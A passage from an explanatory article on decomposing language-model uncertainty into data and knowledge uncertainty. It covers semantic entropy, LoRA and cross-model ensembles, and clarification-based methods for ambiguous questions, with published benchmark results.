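| English-to-German translation | English with its words shuffled | 0.83 | 0.97 |
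| English-to-German translation | French sentences | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| English-to-German translation | German sentences | 0.35 | 0.89 |

The scores of 0.22 and 0.35 are far worse than chance. When the translation models received French or German, they tended to copy the input with high confidence, so total uncertainty was lower than for ordinary English. The ensemble members still differed enough in their probabilities for the reverse measure to detect most of these sentences. In speech recognition, unfamiliar recordings made each model less certain, and the choice of measure hardly mattered.

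An ensemble that generates text can average its members' probabilities at each token or for the whole sentence. Suppose one member gives both tokens of a two-token sentence a probability of 0.9 and another gives both 0.1. Averaging at each token gives the sentence a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while averaging for the whole sentence gives (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Whole-sentence averaging is the consistent choice if one member is assumed to be right throughout, but averaging at each token produced slightly better transcripts and translations and more reliable estimates of knowledge uncertainty. For French sentences, the AUROC of mutual information was 0.65 with averaging at each token and 0.23 with whole-sentence averaging.

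Malinin and Gales trained ten complete translation models, but few people can train even two copies of a large general-purpose language model. Most later researchers therefore look for a substitute for a full ensemble.

### Asking one model many times

The least compute-intensive substitute for an ensemble is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers can vary. But they all come from one set of parameters, so all of the variation counts as data uncertainty under the entropy split, as it does for any ensemble with one member.

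The label is misleading because the variation has several causes. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which has many right answers because it doesn't name the championship. A clear question about an obscure protein may also get varied answers, because the model has learned too little about the protein. And a model may word the same right answer differently each time.

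Semantic entropy removes the effect of differences in wording. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers and use another language model to group those that imply each other in the context of the question. They add up the probabilities within each group, rescale the totals to sum to one, and take the entropy over the groups. If the probabilities aren't available, they use the share of answers in each group.

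Suppose the ten answers contain five wordings, each used twice. Treating every wording as a separate outcome gives an entropy of 2.32 bits, but if all five mean "Paris", the semantic entropy is zero. If six answers name one variant of a protein as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and four name a different variant, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and arithmetic, with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The grouping can go wrong, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so marked a correct date as uncertain. For longer texts, such as biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into single claims,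 generated questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model those questions again.

#### Which uncertainty does semantic entropy measure?

Papers disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. *Semantic Energy* (2025) says that it reflects only data uncertainty, while *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) says that it mixes data and knowledge uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues don't distinguish the two in their analysis, but they attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge.

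The entropy of a language model's predictions is best described as a mixture of data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty. A model that has learned too little about a protein may spread its probability over several possible functions, and the entropy of that distribution can be the same as for an ambiguous question.

A low uncertainty score doesn't rule out data uncertainty or knowledge uncertainty. *Semantic Energy* points out that if a model gives the same wrong answer five times, the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address such consistent errors. Scores can also miss ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that uncertainty scores were lower for under-specified questions than for questions that models answered wrongly. The models tended to pick one interpretation and almost never asked for clarification.

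Predicting errors is a practical reason to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If a model gives different answers to a clear question with one right answer, some of them must be wrong, but different answers to an ambiguous question may all be right. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding information about ambiguity to an uncertainty score improved error prediction for every model, dataset and score tested. The questions were all in English, and the method doesn't yet work with fully automatic ambiguity labels.

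### Small adapters and borrowed models

A closer imitation of a deep ensemble trains several small additions to one large model. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights fixed and learn a compact change to them. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 adapter stores the change to it as two thin matrices with a total of 65,536 entries, about 0.4 per cent as many. One model and many adapters can therefore fit in memory that couldn't hold five large models. Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements in accuracy and the quality of uncertainty estimates.

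The adapters share everything the model learned in pretraining, so they will probably repeat its factual errors. Reward models with shared pretraining had the same weakness.

Models from different companies share less, and they already exist. *CoE* (2026) adapts the entropy split to them by grouping all their answers by meaning and treating each meaning as a class. The data term is the average of the models' semantic entropies. If one model gives the same answer ten times and another gives an answer with a different meaning ten times, each has a semantic entropy of zero, but the pair has 1 bit of knowledge uncertainty.

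#### A test with five models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, skip the grouping and score how similar each pair of answers is in meaning, from 0 to 1. For one model of interest, they define

data uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among its own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of a comparison group

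knowledge uncertainty = total uncertainty − data uncertainty

If a model always gives the same answer and half of the group's answers match it, the data uncertainty is 0 and the knowledge uncertainty is 0.5.

Unlike mutual information, this difference can be negative. Suppose a model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and the similarity between them is 0. Its data uncertainty is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. If the comparison group always gives the first answer, the total uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the knowledge uncertainty is −0.08. If the calculation is repeated with each model as the model of interest, and the comparison group includes all of them, the average result cannot be negative. When similarities are only 0 or 1, that average is the label-wise variance split from the section on measures of ignorance.

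Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten tasks. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. On every task, total uncertainty was better on average than data uncertainty at detecting wrong answers. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The gains were smaller on tasks where correct answers can take many forms.

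The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after the models declined the 20 per cent of questions with the highest uncertainty.

| Dataset | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.2 | 67.2 | 69.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 69.0 | 61.8 | 70.2 |
| NQ-open (search queries) | 57.2 | 52.8 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 54.8 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 |

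Total uncertainty helped by up to three points here but was slightly worse on the last two datasets. Knowledge uncertainty alone predicted errors poorly on trivia and search queries, but it was more useful among answers with the lowest data uncertainty. In the lowest 5 per cent, wrong answers still had clearly higher knowledge uncertainty than right ones, so comparing models can catch some of the consistent errors that semantic entropy misses.

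Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement tended to be less informative when the models had different strengths. Across the datasets, the AUROC of knowledge uncertainty had a correlation of −0.72 with the accuracy gained by always picking the best model for each question. When only one of the five models has learned a fact, its correct answer differs from the other four models' answers. Disagreement on a question with a single right answer shows that some model is wrong, but not which one. Models trained on similar text can also agree on a wrong answer because they all repeat the same misconception.

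On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to chance. In the main experiments, another language model judged which answers were correct, so its mistakes affect those results.

### Showing the model its earlier answers

A single model's answers can reveal some of its knowledge uncertainty if earlier answers influence later ones. In the coin example, only the observer who didn't know the bias changed his prediction after seeing earlier tosses. For him, the mutual information between the first two tosses is 0.08 bits, all of it due to not knowing the bias. This is less than the 0.28 bits between a toss and the bias because one toss is only weak evidence about the bias.

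Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2024. As Hamidieh and colleagues describe it, the method is to ask a model the same question repeatedly, add its previous answers to the prompt and measure inconsistencies in the resulting probabilities. "Name a river in France" has many right answers, and a model that has learned them shouldn't change its probabilities much when the Loire is added to the prompt. If a model has barely learned who wrote an obscure novel, adding a name to the prompt may make that name much more probable.

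According to Hamidieh and colleagues, the method outperforms simpler measures mainly on questions with several right answers, and its advantage is limited on ordinary questions with one. This is plausible because a clear question with one right answer involves little data uncertainty, so varied answers already indicate missing knowledge.

The method can't detect a wrong answer that the model always gives, since repeating it in the prompt changes nothing. A model may also follow its prompt for reasons unrelated to ignorance. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) gave correct or misleading context to three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and both kinds strongly affected their answers. So the prompt's influence on an answer is only indirect evidence that the model's knowledge is weak.

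### Ensembles of clarified questions

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, keep the model fixed and vary the question. A language model first writes several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US" for the question "Who is the president of this country?" The main model then answers each clarified version, and the average of its predictions is the ensemble's prediction. The entropy split becomes

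total uncertainty = disagreement between clarified versions + average entropy of clarified versions

Hou and colleagues interpret the disagreement as data uncertainty, although disagreement in an ensemble is usually interpreted as knowledge uncertainty. Members of an ordinary ensemble answer the same question but have learned different things, so their disagreement suggests uncertainty due to what they have learned. Hou and colleagues instead give one model different versions of the question, so disagreement among its answers suggests that the uncertainty comes from the question.

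Suppose the clarifications name four countries and the model is certain of each country's president. The total uncertainty is 2 bits, all from disagreement, and the user should say which country they mean. Now suppose the question is who was mayor of a particular village in 1950, and the model is split evenly between two names. There is nothing to clarify, so all the versions are the same and the disagreement is zero. The 1 bit of uncertainty remains within each version, so the remedy is to look up the answer rather than rephrase the question.

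The remaining entropy estimates knowledge uncertainty only if ambiguity is the only source of data uncertainty, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the answer to "Will the next toss of this fair coin land heads?" has 1 bit of entropy however clearly the question is phrased, all of it data uncertainty.

Small differences in method can reverse the interpretation again. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) also rewrites the question, but uses the rewrites to estimate knowledge uncertainty. This interpretation makes sense if every version keeps the original meaning, because a model that has learned the answer should then give that answer each time.

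#### How well it finds ambiguous questions

Hou and colleagues used GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of search queries that people have marked as ambiguous or clear. They also made AmbigInst, a set of tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. The table gives the AUROC for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.66 |
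| Data uncertainty, varying the worked examples in the prompt | 0.54 | not tested |
| Disagreement between generated clarifications | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Disagreement between the datasets' own clarifications | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The second row is an attempt at an ordinary ensemble, in which each member sees different worked examples before the question. Its average data uncertainty was 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions, so it didn't separate them. The gap between the last two rows shows that much of the difficulty is in thinking of the right clarifications. Ambiguity in AmbigQA is often subtle, and people notice some of it only after reading an encyclopedia article.

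In the AmbigQA test, average disagreement was 0.28 for clear questions and 0.67 for ambiguous ones. Some of this disagreement probably comes from ignorance, since a model that hasn't learned an answer may guess differently whenever the wording changes. *From Answers to Interpretations* calls this epistemic leakage, and measures the uncertainty of the interpretations without answering them. Its method detected ambiguity better than answer-based methods, produced estimates that were less correlated with knowledge uncertainty, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Speed matters in applications such as medical question answering, where *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) argues that estimates have to fit within strict response times.

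Looking at the answers can still help, because different interpretations of a question may have the same answer. "Which city hosted the 2012 Summer Games?" could refer to the Olympics or the Paralympics, but both were in London. A method that only compares interpretations might ask the user which was meant, even though the reply wouldn't change the answer.

### Is an unclear question data uncertainty?

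Hou and colleagues call ambiguity irreducible because no amount of learning would remove it, but they also propose to reduce it by asking the user. In June 2025, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* pointed out this conflict and argued that uncertainty about parameters is too narrow a definition of knowledge uncertainty for language models. It proposes to count any uncertainty that could be reduced by an available experiment, such as a question to the user, a different prompt template or a new set of worked examples. The reducible part is the average drop in the answer's entropy when this context is added. Hou and colleagues calculate the same quantity but label it irreducible. The wider definition suits someone using a finished model, who can't retrain it but can easily add a sentence to the prompt. A developer deciding whether to buy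 training data has good reason to keep the narrower one, because more data won't reveal which country a user has in mind.

The proposal has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Someone has to think of each possible source of uncertainty before measuring it, and obtaining real clarifications or documents can take a lot of time or money. The paper also suggests selecting the clarification that reduces entropy the most, which, taken literally, would favour whichever interpretation makes the model most certain. If a model has learned who is president of France but not of Nauru, this rule would choose France even for a user in Nauru. A safer approach, which the paper credits to Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), is to choose the question whose possible replies would reduce entropy most on average and let the user answer it.

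Two categories may also be too few. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) divides uncertainty into three parts, which come from the input, missing knowledge and the random choice of tokens. It estimates the knowledge part with a small ensemble of LoRA adapters. On TriviaQA, the random choice of tokens contributed more to uncertainty in smaller models, while larger models were more sensitive to how the question was phrased.

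Some under-specified requests need no clarification. A user who asks for a post announcing a research job may be happy with any of a hundred different drafts. The entropy over meanings would be high, but none of the drafts would be wrong. If the user has a particular audience and length in mind, the same entropy reflects a risk of an unsuitable draft. The two cases differ in what the user wants, so we can't tell which one applies from the model's probabilities for the request alone.
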